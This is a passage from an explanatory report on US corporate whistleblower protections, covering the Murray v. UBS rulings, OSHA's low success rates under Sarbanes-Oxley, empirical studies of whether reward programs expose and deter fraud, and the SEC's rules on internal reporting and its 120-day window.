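| Situation | Claim available | Back pay if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| Told only compliance, complained to OSHA within 180 days | Section 806 | $240,000 |
| Told only compliance, missed the 180-day deadline | None | $0 |
| Told only compliance, at a private firm with no listed clients | None | $0 |
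| Also wrote to the SEC before the dismissal | Dodd-Frank, and Section 806 if she complains to OSHA in time | $480,000 |

Emailing the SEC is therefore worth $240,000 to her, but only if she does it before the bank retaliates. An employee who trusts her company enough to report to it first may not realize she needs to report to the SEC until she has lost her job, when it is too late to gain Dodd-Frank protection. This is a particular problem for lawyers and auditors, whose professional duties may require them to confront the client or company before going to the SEC.

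The Court unanimously read the definition as Congress wrote it, and probably could not have done otherwise. But the result conflicts with the award program, which can pay a higher percentage to people who report internally first, and only Congress can fix that.

### Murray: what the employee must prove

Trevor Murray wrote research reports on securities backed by commercial mortgages for clients of the Swiss bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and gave his own views. According to the Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), he complained to his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, in December 2011 and January 2012 that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. He called this unethical and illegal. Schumacher told him to "write what the business line wanted".

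Schumacher had recently given Murray a very strong performance review, but he now recommended that UBS either cut Murray's job or move him to the trading desk, where he would not have to certify anything. The desk didn't want him, and UBS fired him in February 2012. UBS told the jury that difficult markets and a $2 billion trading loss in London had forced it to cut jobs.

The Supreme Court dates Schumacher's recommendation to shortly after the January complaint, but Myrna Pérez, a dissenting appeals judge, dates it to two days before. If Pérez is right, only the December complaint could have prompted the recommendation.

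The jury found for Murray in 2017. He won $903,300 in damages and $1.769 million for legal fees and costs. An employee who has just lost her salary can rarely bring a case like that unless a lawyer is willing to wait for payment.

In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on February 8, 2024, holding that Section 806 doesn't require retaliatory intent, which it took to mean something like ill will. An employer that treats a whistleblower worse because he reported breaks the law, even if it moved him because it sincerely thought he would be happier elsewhere.

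UBS had warned that this would punish innocent employers. It gave the example of a company that cuts an employee's job because his report drove away a client and left him with no work. The Court answered that the company would win if it would have cut the job even if the client had left for some other reason. Justice Samuel Alito stressed in a concurring opinion that the employee must still prove that his report played some part in the employer's reasoning.

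On February 10, 2025, a year after Murray's victory, the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again, by two votes to one, because the trial judge had told jurors that Murray's complaints needed to have "tended to affect in any way" his dismissal. The majority in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) held that a whistleblower's report must actually cause the dismissal or help to cause it. Under the judge's wording, jurors might have held UBS liable because whistleblowing tends to get people fired in general. They might also have counted an effect that made the dismissal no more likely, as when a company consults a lawyer before firing someone who has complained.

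The jury had also found that UBS failed to prove it would have fired Murray anyway, but the majority said this finding was not enough to uphold the verdict. Jurors who think there is a 65 percent chance that a report played no part in a dismissal should reject the employee's claim, yet they could still find the employer's evidence less than clear and convincing.

Pérez replied that no reasonable juror would have misread the instruction. During deliberations, the jury asked the judge in a note whose part in the decision counted, for example whether it included someone who merely failed to defend Murray. The jurors were asking how UBS came to fire Murray in particular, which makes Pérez's account of this jury more convincing. The majority could point out that the trial judge had called the case one of the closest ever to come before the court, so small errors might have mattered. The majority's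 wording, "caused or helped cause", is also clearer for future juries.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Murray (2025) asked the Supreme Court to review his case again, arguing that eight other appeals courts used the definition the Second Circuit had rejected. According to the Second Circuit, none of those courts had been deciding what to tell a jury. UBS called the disagreement "pure semantics", and Murray replied that a court would be unlikely to throw out a verdict over semantics. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on November 24, 2025 (SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025)). Murray had no judgment he could collect almost 14 years after UBS fired him, even though he had won before a jury and before the Supreme Court.

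### How often employees win

Most claims never reach a jury. An OSHA investigator first checks that the complaint meets the legal requirements, then asks the employer for its side and lets the employee respond. The investigator may interview witnesses and read documents, and OSHA sometimes tries to mediate, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. In a Section 806 case, either side can then ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge.

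Employees rarely won retaliation claims in the first three years of Section 806. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, by the legal scholar Richard Moberly (2007), examined more than 700 decisions from that period. Employees won 3.6 percent of the cases OSHA decided, or about 13 of the 361 counted by the blog The D&O Diary. They won 6.5 percent of appeals. Many lost because officials read the law's limits strictly, for example on which companies it covered. When OSHA did consider why the employer had acted, employers won almost 90 percent of the time, according to Compliance Week. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying the burden of proof.

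The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported that by the middle of 2010, the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066. Corporate defense lawyers told the Center that employees lost because their complaints were weak. That July, Congress widened Section 806 and extended the deadline for filing a complaint from 90 days to 180.

OSHA's more recent figures show that the share of claims it upholds has stayed very low. The table covers only Section 806 claims. Each row's results include claims filed in earlier years, so they can outnumber that year's new cases.

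| Fiscal year | New cases | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Moved to court | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 155 | 3 | 32 | 92 | 16 | 20 |
| 2019 | 125 | 1 | 21 | 92 | 15 | 19 |
| 2020 | 143 | 0 | 35 | 75 | 22 | 12 |
| 2021 | 69 | 1 | 29 | 66 | 18 | 15 |
| 2022 | 85 | 2 | 22 | 68 | 6 | 7 |
| 2023 | 106 | 2 | 17 | 73 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 683 | 9 | 156 | 466 | 89 | 83 |

OSHA upheld 9 of 803 claims (1.1 percent), and another 19 percent ended in a settlement. Successful claims can lead to large awards, such as the more than $22 million that OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to pay. In October 2022, OSHA also ordered ExxonMobil to reinstate two employees the company had fired on suspicion of leaking information to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to EHS Daily Advisor.

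OSHA also opened fewer new cases, down from 235 in FY2008 to less than half that number in FY2023, according to its *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received*. Some employees may now go straight to court under Dodd-Frank, but the decline could also reflect less retaliation or less faith in OSHA, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

### What a low win rate can and cannot prove

A success rate of 1 percent does not by itself show that the law protects employees poorly, because the rate would be low even under a generous law if the strong claims settled. Suppose 100 employees file claims, 20 strong and 80 weak, and OSHA would uphold 90 percent of the strong ones and 5 percent of the weak ones. If OSHA decides them all, 22 employees win. If employers instead settle 18 of the strong claims, OSHA decides the remaining 82 and upholds about 6, or 7 percent. The success rate falls from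 22 to 7 percent under the same law and the same investigators, and the employees with strong claims may be better off for having settled early.

Weak claims are also easy to file, because complaining to OSHA is free and doesn't require a lawyer. An employee who lost her job for another reason may honestly believe it was retaliation. Between FY2018 and FY2023, OSHA upheld 1.1 percent of claims across all the whistleblower laws it enforces, the same rate as under Section 806, so the low rate can't be due to anything peculiar to financial cases.

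Settlements do not prove that the law works, because an employee who expects to lose will accept very little, and OSHA's table counts settlements without giving the amounts. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that OSHA's data somewhat overstated how often whistleblowers got a favorable outcome.

Moberly's finding on causation is better evidence of weak protection than the overall win rate, because the cases decided on causation had already met the technical requirements. Many of them may still have been weak on the facts. To determine whether protection is weak, an independent reviewer would have to reread a random sample of dismissed files, reapply the burden of proof, and find out what employees received in settlements.

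### Delay and the plan to move the claims

OSHA does not publish how long a typical Section 806 claim takes. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* gives the average age of unfinished whistleblower investigations of all kinds, which fell from 187 days to 151 in FY2025 after special teams worked through the oldest cases. This age covers only the time a case has been open so far. If cases arrive steadily and all take equally long, the average unfinished case is halfway through, so a full investigation would take about 300 days. If some take far longer than others, the average full investigation is shorter than that.

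Many employees probably wait longer than the 180 days after which they may go to court, but only 89 of the 803 Section 806 claims left OSHA that way. Employees who go to court have to pay a lawyer or find one who will work for a share of the winnings, and Murray's legal bill suggests why few lawyers would take a modest claim on those terms.

OSHA had the equivalent of 141 full-time whistleblower staff in FY2025 and funding for 114 in FY2026. Its FY2027 budget request proposes moving responsibility for Section 806 and 23 other laws to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, along with 38 of those posts. OSHA would keep only complaints about workplace safety. It says complaints under the 24 laws, which make up about 30 percent of the total, have slowed its safety cases considerably.

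By that measure, the proposal would not leave the other laws short of staff, since 38 posts are a third of the total. It might even help, because a smaller team could specialize. Section 806 accounted for only 3 percent of OSHA's new whistleblower cases in FY2023, and the GAO found that investigators often wanted more training and legal help with complex statutes. But the new office would also take over other civil rights work, and moving unfinished cases between offices is likely to delay them at first.

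### Cases brought by the SEC

The SEC can enforce the Dodd-Frank ban on retaliation itself, but it has rarely done so. It brought its first case in 2014 against Paradigm Capital Management, a hedge fund adviser whose head trader had reported improper trades to the SEC. After learning of his report, the firm removed him as head trader, had him investigate the conduct he had reported and made him a compliance assistant. Paradigm paid about $2.2 million, but most of that was repaid profit from the trades and only $300,000 was a penalty. The trader later received an award of more than $600,000.

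In 2016 the gambling machine company International Game Technology paid $500,000 in the SEC's first case about retaliation alone. It had fired an employee with good performance reviews who told managers and the SEC that its accounts might be wrong. Later that year the SEC penalized SandRidge Energy, partly for firing an employee who kept questioning internally how the company calculated its oil and gas reserves. Since *Digital Realty*, the SEC can't bring a retaliation case like SandRidge's unless the employee has also reported to the SEC.

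When the SEC brings a retaliation case, the employee is spared the cost of suing, but the penalty goes to the SEC and doesn't restore the employee's job or salary. Paradigm's trader was compensated only because his original tip had led to sanctions of more than $1 million. An employee whose tip leads to smaller sanctions, or none, has to bring her own claim to be compensated.

### Employees outside the United States

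Neither law normally protects people who work abroad, even if their employer's shares trade in New York. Liu Meng-Lin, a compliance officer for Siemens in China, said the German company had fired him for objecting to suspected bribery in medical equipment sales. The Second Circuit rejected his Dodd-Frank claim in 2014 because the events had taken place almost entirely outside the United States.

Employees outside the United States may not be protected even if they work for American customers. Tayo Daramola lived in Canada and worked remotely for the Canadian subsidiary of the software company Oracle, on projects for colleges in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California ruled that he could not sue under either law, because he was a Canadian employee of a Canadian company.

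The award program has no such limit. In 2014 the SEC granted more than $30 million to an informant living abroad. If Dana worked in the bank's London office, the SEC could pay her for her tip, but she would have to rely on British employment law if the bank then fired her.

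## Statistical studies of whether whistleblowing exposes and deters fraud

Court records show how judges treat employees who have reported, but not whether the reports did any good, so economists and accounting researchers have studied that question by comparing large numbers of companies and cases. They have fairly direct evidence that employees expose fraud, but their evidence that rewards prevent it relies on indirect statistical measures of fraud.

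### Who exposes fraud

For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck and colleagues started with shareholder lawsuits against US companies that had at least $750 million in assets. They dropped suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and further screening left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who had started the exposure. For example, they credited Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the Enron whistleblower.

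Companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17 percent, more than any other group. Short sellers exposed 22, auditors 16 and the SEC 10.

Employees exposed seven of the 17 health care frauds (41 percent) but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14 percent). Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often bring a qui tam suit and share in the recovery. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for the number of management layers at companies in each industry.

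This is suggestive, but the finding rests on only four or five extra cases, because employees would have exposed two or three of the health care frauds at the rate for other industries. The paper lists qui tam suits at four health care companies, and Donald McLendon was the whistleblower at two of them. Some of the other informants had different motives. Doctors at PhyCor wanted better working conditions, and Weston Smith, a HealthSouth vice president who later received a 27-month sentence, had his own legal liability to worry about. On the other hand, the comparison group included defense contractors such as Raytheon, whose employees could also bring qui tam suits. That would make rewards look less effective than they are.

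Dyck and colleagues also checked whether rewards attract baseless accusations by comparing the share of shareholder suits they had screened out as frivolous in health care and elsewhere. By their counts, this was 13 of 30 suits in health care (43 percent) and 272 of 471 elsewhere (58 percent). (The paper prints 36.7 percent for health care, which does not match its counts.) With only 30 health care suits, the gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also a poor test of whether employees make false claims, because investors, not employees, bring shareholder suits.

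### What reporting costs the employee

In 14 of the 17 cases where the employee's name became public, the employee lost the job, quit under pressure or had to accept very different duties. These were large scandals, and the cases include only employees who had decided that reporting was worth the risk, since those who expected worse presumably kept quiet.

Dey and colleagues studied a much larger group, people who had filed False Claims Act suits, and found milder consequences. Of 897 employees who had complained internally before suing, 37 percent said the company had fired them, and about a fifth reported no retaliation. The researchers found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers. On average, they were out of work for 1.1 years, and 52 percent then found a job at least as good as their old one. These career figures may understate the harm, because people whose careers collapsed may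 be less likely to keep a profile.

Dey and colleagues also used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age and position. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years after the suit. Over ten years, $6,500 a year adds up to $65,000, far less than the expected loss of $200,000 in Dana's example.

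The true loss is probably larger, because the researchers could not see anyone's pay and instead used the median income of the neighborhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but stayed in the same neighborhood would show no loss of income.

Dey and colleagues estimate that the average whistleblower can expect a reward of about $140,000, more than enough to cover the measured loss. They reach this figure by multiplying an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 percent share. But at that rate, more than four in five suits bring no settlement, so most whistleblowers bear the loss without any reward. The others wait an average of four years to receive one.

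### Do whistleblowers help regulators punish fraud?

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared SEC and Justice Department false-accounting cases that involved a whistleblower with those that did not. They identified most of the whistleblowers from complaints employees filed with OSHA between 2002 and 2010, which OSHA must pass on to the SEC. The table gives the estimates from ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017).

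| | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentences | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

The researchers warn that the data are heavily skewed, so these figures should be read with caution. An early draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), covered cases back to 1978 and estimated the extra penalty on companies at about $77 million, compared with about $22 million in the table.

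The two versions' findings on speed also seem to conflict. In the published paper, regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved, while in the draft the whole enforcement process took about ten months longer. Both could be true, since a whistleblower may help regulators open a case quickly and then give them more to investigate.

The main problem is that a large fraud has more witnesses and also attracts heavier penalties. Whistleblowers would therefore appear in the cases with the heaviest penalties even if they contributed nothing. Call and colleagues adjusted for signs of a serious fraud, such as how long it lasted, how far the share price fell and how many top executives were involved, but could not adjust for everything that makes one case worse than another.

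They also could not tell whether regulators had used what the whistleblowers knew. Of the 148 whistleblower cases, 135 involved a complaint that came after the investigation had begun. A late informant can still be valuable, and the SEC often pays people who help with investigations already open. But some of the OSHA complaints may have resulted from the investigation, if companies under scrutiny punished employees they suspected of talking. Nearly all the complaints also came before Dodd-Frank, so the study can't show what paying whistleblowers adds.

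### How to measure deterrence

Most research on deterrence uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in two groups. Suppose a reward law affects some firms and not others, and researchers can count every fraud. The numbers below are frauds per thousand firms.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected firms | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Unaffected firms | 90 | 75 | −15 |

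Frauds fell from 100 to 70 at the firms the law affected. They also fell by 15 at firms the law did not reach, perhaps because the economy was recovering. If the affected firms would have improved by the same amount without the law, they would have had 85 frauds. On that assumption, the law prevented 15 of those 85, or about 18 percent.

The calculation depends on that assumption. If fraud at the affected firms would have fallen by 25 anyway, the law prevented only five. Researchers can check whether fraud followed the same trend in both groups before the law, but they can't observe what would have happened afterward without it.

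Researchers can count only exposed frauds, so difference-in-differences can suggest that a law increased fraud when the law actually reduced it. Suppose the firms affected by the law and the comparison firms each start with 100 frauds, of which 30 are exposed. The law then cuts fraud at the affected firms to 80 and raises the share exposed to half, so 40 are exposed. Nothing changes at the comparison firms. The difference-in-differences estimate is then 10 additional frauds, even though the law prevented 20.

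Researchers who study deterrence tend to look for suspicious patterns in companies' published accounts, which they can measure whether or not anyone has caught the company committing fraud.

### Did the SEC's program deter accounting fraud?

Dodd-Frank's whistleblower provisions reached all listed US companies at almost the same time, which left no obvious group of unaffected firms for comparison. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) instead used companies already exposed to state versions of the False Claims Act. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had versions broad enough to cover financial fraud. If a company cheated its shareholders and one of them was a state pension fund, a whistleblower could argue that the company had defrauded the state, and claim a reward. Companies with these funds as shareholders already had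 some reason to fear paid informants, so Dodd-Frank should have changed less for them.

Berger and Lee measured the risk of fraud with the F-score, which uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely it is to have manipulated them. After Dodd-Frank, the risk at newly exposed companies fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to the others, depending on the statistical model. Audit fees did not change detectably, so companies do not seem to have paid for the improvement through more expensive audits. Berger and Lee did not assess the program's other costs.

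They also found that the risk of fraud fell by 11.5 percent when the state laws first exposed companies to whistleblowers, and that it fell more where the financial incentives were stronger. Lee's earlier doctoral dissertation had estimated the effect of the state laws at 7 percent.

This is a clever way around a hard problem, but it assumes that managers knew, or acted as if they knew, that a pension fund's shareholding exposed them to a state whistleblower law. That is a strong assumption to make about a chief financial officer in another state. Companies that attract public pension funds may also have recovered differently from the financial crisis. A lower F-score could mean that managers had become more honest or that they had learned to make false accounts look ordinary.

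Berger and Lee estimate that Dodd-Frank keeps about 1.9 percent of large listed companies from committing fraud. They get this by multiplying 17 percent, the middle of their range, by an estimate from Dyck and colleagues that 11.2 percent of such companies commit fraud. The result is only a rough illustration, because the 17 percent is a relative change in a risk score for some companies, while the 11.2 percent is an estimate of actual fraud among all large ones.

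Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu studied accruals, the income and expenses that a company records before cash changes hands, at US companies from 2006 to 2014. Accruals are a normal part of accounting, but abnormal ones can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), they report that abnormal accruals were about 11 percent lower after the program began.

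A simple before-and-after comparison over those years proves little, because the financial crisis falls in the middle of the first half. Wiedman and Zhu therefore made three further comparisons:

- Abnormal accruals did not fall significantly at health care companies, whose employees could already earn qui tam rewards.
- They fell by more at US companies than at Canadian ones, which the program mostly did not affect.
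- Among 224 companies with rated internal reporting systems, aggressive accounting fell most where the systems were poor.

None of these comparisons is decisive. Demand for health care holds up better than most spending in a recession, Canadian companies were not subject to the rest of Dodd-Frank either, and companies with poor internal systems may have had more room to improve. But a rival explanation would have to account for all three results, which makes the study more convincing than the 11 percent figure alone. Wiedman and Zhu again reported a significant fall in the likelihood of fraudulent accounts in the published version, *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (2023).

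The two teams' results agree, but both rely on accounting patterns, so any flaw in that approach would affect both. Wiedman and two other researchers used share prices instead. They found that US shares rose relative to Canadian and global ones around the events between 2009 and 2011 that led to the program. Investors apparently expected the program to do more good than harm, though much other news also moved share prices in those years.

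### Companies after an accusation

A whistleblower might also deter further misconduct at the company she reports. Wilde tested this in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, using retaliation complaints to OSHA. He compared 317 listed companies whose employees had complained between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies that had no known complaint, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*. The accused companies had fewer accounting irregularities and avoided tax less aggressively, and the change lasted at least two years after the year of the complaint.

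Part of this improvement might have happened anyway. Employees are most likely to report a company when its accounts are at their worst, and accounts tend to improve from that point. A complaint may also coincide with other pressures, such as new auditors or an SEC inquiry.

POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* points out that the sample also leaves out whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation complaint. A company that thanked its whistleblower and corrected its accounts would not be among the 317, and could be in the comparison group. If so, Wilde's estimate would be too low.

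### Do larger rewards bring meritless suits?

Employers have long objected that paying whistleblowers attracts weak or invented claims. Dey and colleagues tested this using three federal appeals court decisions that made qui tam suits more profitable in some parts of the country. A 1994 decision weakened the government's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined. A 2002 decision let whistleblowers recover more than they had originally claimed, and a 2007 decision allowed penalties far above the actual damage. The researchers compared changes in the courts bound by each decision with changes elsewhere, using 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012.

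After the decisions, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits that it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percentage points. Employees were no less likely than before to have complained inside the company first.

Together, these results show what the extra suits were like. At the average rate in the data, 185 of every 1,000 suits settle. If larger rewards raise the number of suits to 1,069 and the settlement rate to 21.5 percent, about 230 settle. That is 45 more settlements and 24 more suits that do not settle. The extra suits therefore settle at a much higher rate than the original ones, which is the opposite of what the employers' objection predicts.

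Settlement is an imperfect sign of merit, since a company may pay to end a weak case, especially when the penalties for losing have gone up. A long investigation can also mean that a case is confusing. The Justice Department's decision to join is probably the best of the three signs, because its lawyers must spend their own time on the case. Dey and colleagues checked whether the department had simply become more active in those courts. The fraud suits it filed without whistleblowers changed significantly less than the qui tam suits.

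About 2,500 more suits from the period were still sealed, so roughly a third of the total is missing. An SEC tip is also much easier to file than a lawsuit, because a whistleblower who sues nearly always needs a lawyer willing to take the case. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that larger SEC awards would bring in more worthless tips.

Dey and colleagues had been more worried in a 2019 draft, because only 30 percent of the suits they examined had settled. That rate is a reason to think many qui tam suits are weak, but it doesn't show that raising the reward makes the average suit weaker.

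### Payment, anonymity and protection arrived together

Dodd-Frank introduced awards, anonymous reporting through a lawyer and a new right to sue over retaliation together. If the law deterred fraud, any of these could have been responsible, or managers may have reacted to the publicity around them. The state laws that Berger and Lee used don't separate these effects either, because legislatures modeled them on the federal False Claims Act, which also combines rewards with a ban on retaliation.

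The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 comes closer to a test of protection without payment. It gave employees a retaliation claim and required listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, but it offered no reward. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18 to 13 percent, and concluded that the protection had not encouraged people to come forward. The evidence for this is weak, because only five employees exposed frauds in the later period and the share exposed by auditors, who faced new duties and greater liability, rose from 6 to 24 percent. Excluding the auditors' cases, the employees' share fell only slightly, from 20 to 17 percent.

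Other research suggests that reducing the financial harm from retaliation does increase reporting. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, who also worked on the qui tam study, found in a 2021 paper that employees filed more workplace safety complaints after states raised unemployment benefits, which replace some of the income people lose when they are fired. The qui tam study isolates the effect of payment fairly well, since the court decisions raised rewards without changing the protection against retaliation. But both papers measured how many people reported, not how much misconduct their reports prevented. None of these studies tested the effect of anonymity separately.

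Spagnolo and Nyreröd's survey of the research, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, calls the evidence on reward programs "rather encouraging". That is a fair assessment of the programs as a whole, but it offers little help to a legislature that wants to adopt only part of one.

The SEC could help isolate the effect of payment with data it already has. The 30 percent presumption, in force since December 2020, made many awards of up to $5 million larger. Other rule changes that took effect at the same time, including a revision of who qualifies for protection against retaliation, applied to cases of all sizes. Researchers with access to the confidential files could compare tips about smaller frauds, where the informant could now expect more money, with tips about frauds too large to qualify, before and after the change.

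## Reporting inside the company and reporting to a regulator

When the SEC proposed its award rules in November 2010, companies objected most strongly that employees could claim an award without telling their employer about the problem. They feared that employees would bypass the compliance department to get the money. Whistleblower advocates feared that requiring employees to report internally first would warn the wrongdoers and expose employees to retaliation.

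### The dispute over telling the company first

In a letter to Ontario's securities regulator, Wiedman (2015) summarized the comments the SEC received. All 283 companies that addressed the question objected to letting employees go straight to the SEC, while 75 of 76 individuals supported it. The SEC also received more than 800 copies of a form letter against sending whistleblowers to their "potentially corrupt bosses first". The companies' objections were not all independent, because in-house lawyers at 250 corporations had signed a single letter from their professional association.

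The companies argued that if they heard about misconduct first, they could stop it sooner and then report it to the SEC themselves. Compliance staff could also clear up misunderstandings, which would spare the SEC some bad tips. The advocates replied that the managers who received a report might be the people committing the fraud, and a warning would give them time to destroy documents or influence witnesses. Compliance staff could also weaken a report before passing it on. Barclays' compliance department had done this in 2007, when it relayed a submitter's written protest about LIBOR to the FSA as an innocuous phone call, though the public didn't know that yet.

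The SEC sided mostly with the advocates on May 25, 2011. Two Democratic commissioners and the chairman, Mary Schapiro, an independent, voted for the rules, and two Republicans voted against them, according to Hudson's *In Setback for Corporate Lobbyists, Whistleblowers Can Take Tips First*. The SEC (2011) reasoned that a significant number of people would report to it for an award but would stay silent if they had to report to their employer first. It cited support from lawyers and groups that work with whistleblowers, who had a stake in the outcome. It also conceded that awards might draw some employees away from internal reporting.

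In July 2011 a Republican congressman, Michael Grimm, introduced a bill to deny awards to employees who had not told their employer first, but the bill never left committee.

### The 120-day rule

The SEC encourages whistleblowers to report internally but does not require it. It counts an internal report as a reason to raise the award percentage, and it added two other incentives.

If an employee reports internally and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. This keeps her ahead of anyone who takes the same information to the SEC after that day. The SEC first proposed 90 days, but companies said that was too short for a proper investigation.

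The second incentive gives the employee credit for what her company discovers. Suppose Dana knows only about the bad loans in her own division, and the bank's investigators find the same practice in four others. If the bank gives its findings to the SEC, the SEC credits Dana with all of them, provided she reported internally before or at the same time as she went to the SEC. Without those findings, her own tip might not have contained enough information to earn an award.

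The timeline below shows how the 120 days work if Dana has a colleague, Marcus, who goes straight to the SEC.

| Date | Days since Dana's report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 0 | Dana emails the bank's compliance department about the loans |
| April 10 | 40 | Marcus tips off the SEC about the same loans, and its staff open an investigation |
| May 30 | 90 | Dana's deadline under the SEC's original proposal |
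| June 20 | 111 | Dana sends her information to the SEC |
| June 29 | 120 | Dana's deadline under the final rule |

The SEC dates Dana's tip to March 1 and treats her as the first informant, as long as her information was specific and credible enough to start an investigation. Marcus can still receive an award if his information contributed significantly to the case. If Dana waits until July 10 to report to the SEC, she loses the March date and has to meet the same stricter test as Marcus. To claim the March date, she has to prove when she told the bank and what she said, so an email is safer than a conversation.

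The earlier date helps Dana only with the award. If the bank fires her in May, before she has told the SEC, she has no Dodd-Frank retaliation claim under the *Digital Realty* ruling. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) gives that ruling as a likely reason for the year's record number of tips. Dana's safest course is to tell the bank and the SEC on the same day. She then keeps both her protection and the SEC's incentives for internal reporting, but the bank doesn't get the head start that companies had asked for.

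### Restrictions on compliance staff and auditors

The compliance officer who reads Dana's email could forward it to the SEC that afternoon and claim an award for it. The SEC called this "front running". To prevent it, the agency generally does not pay for information from:

- executives, directors and partners who learned of the misconduct because someone reported it to them, or through the company's own compliance process;
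- employees whose main job is compliance or internal audit, and outsiders the company hires to do that work or to investigate possible violations;
- accountants who learned of a client's violation during an audit or other work that securities law requires.

The restriction also covers people who got the information from someone on this list, such as an assistant who learned it from an executive. But it is narrower than the SEC's first proposal, which would have covered supervisors at every level. An executive who discovers on her own that other senior managers are committing fraud can still claim an award. An auditor can report her own accounting firm for breaking securities law or professional standards. If that tip leads to a successful case against the client, she can receive an award for that case too.

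People in these jobs can claim an award in three exceptional cases. The first is when they reasonably believe that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. The second is when they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation, for example by destroying documents. The third is when 120 days have passed since they told their supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. If the supervisor, committee or officer already knew about the problem, the 120 days start when the informant learned of it.

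Dana must report to the SEC within 120 days to keep her early date, while the compliance officer who received her email normally has to wait at least 120 days before claiming. If the officer tells nobody, and her superiors don't already know, her 120 days never start, so she can't qualify by keeping the complaint to herself.

Some whistleblower advocates objected that the restrictions excluded the people most likely to know about fraud. Many companies and their lawyers wanted no exceptions at all. The SEC's compromise is reasonable, because employees would have little reason to trust a compliance department whose staff could collect awards by reporting their complaints to the SEC. Its weakest part is the exception for preventing harm. In most cases, the SEC expects people who use it to show that management knew a violation was imminent and was doing nothing to stop it, which a junior auditor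 may find hard to prove.

### Did employees bypass their companies?

Companies fear that employees will skip internal reporting, but the usual counterevidence is that most whistleblowers who received awards had told their employer first. Mondaq reports that 80 percent of award recipients in FY2015 had done so, and JD Supra reports the same of more than 75 percent of whistleblowers in 2021. These percentages probably cover only insiders, since outsiders have no employer to tell. According to JD Supra, the SEC no longer publishes the figure.

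The percentages show that many whistleblowers try their employer first, but not how many internal reports companies lost because of awards. Suppose 1,000 employees a year notice accounting fraud, and all of them would tell their companies if there were no awards. The table shows two possible effects of offering awards.

| | Large diversion | Small diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the SEC | 100 | 10 |
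| Tell the company first, then the SEC | 300 | 30 |
| Tell only the company | 600 | 960 |
| Share of SEC informants who told the company first | 75% | 75% |
| Internal reports lost | 10% | 1% |

The SEC would publish the same 75 percent in both cases, although companies lost ten times as many reports in the first. Award recipients are also a small and unusual group. They had evidence strong enough to win an award, and many may have gone to the SEC because their employer ignored them.

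Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards in qui tam suits did not make employees less likely to complain internally before suing, which suggests that rewards do not divert many reports away from the company. But employees may be more tempted to skip the company when they can send a tip to the SEC, which takes less effort than a lawsuit.

Two workplace surveys are less useful here because neither measured the effect of awards, but both suggest that companies have a lot of influence over whether employees come to them. The Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit that surveyed workers about misconduct, found in 2010 that people were more likely to report when they were comfortable with their company's internal system. According to NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for other firms, nearly 30 percent of managers in a 2014 survey by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer said their company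 actively discouraged whistleblowing.

A useful survey would ask employees, before and after August 2011, whom they had told about fraud and about misconduct that doesn't qualify for an award, such as harassment. If awards were drawing people away from internal reporting, internal reports of fraud should have fallen relative to those of harassment. Hotline companies could make a similar comparison using their own records.

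### The companies that lobbied hardest

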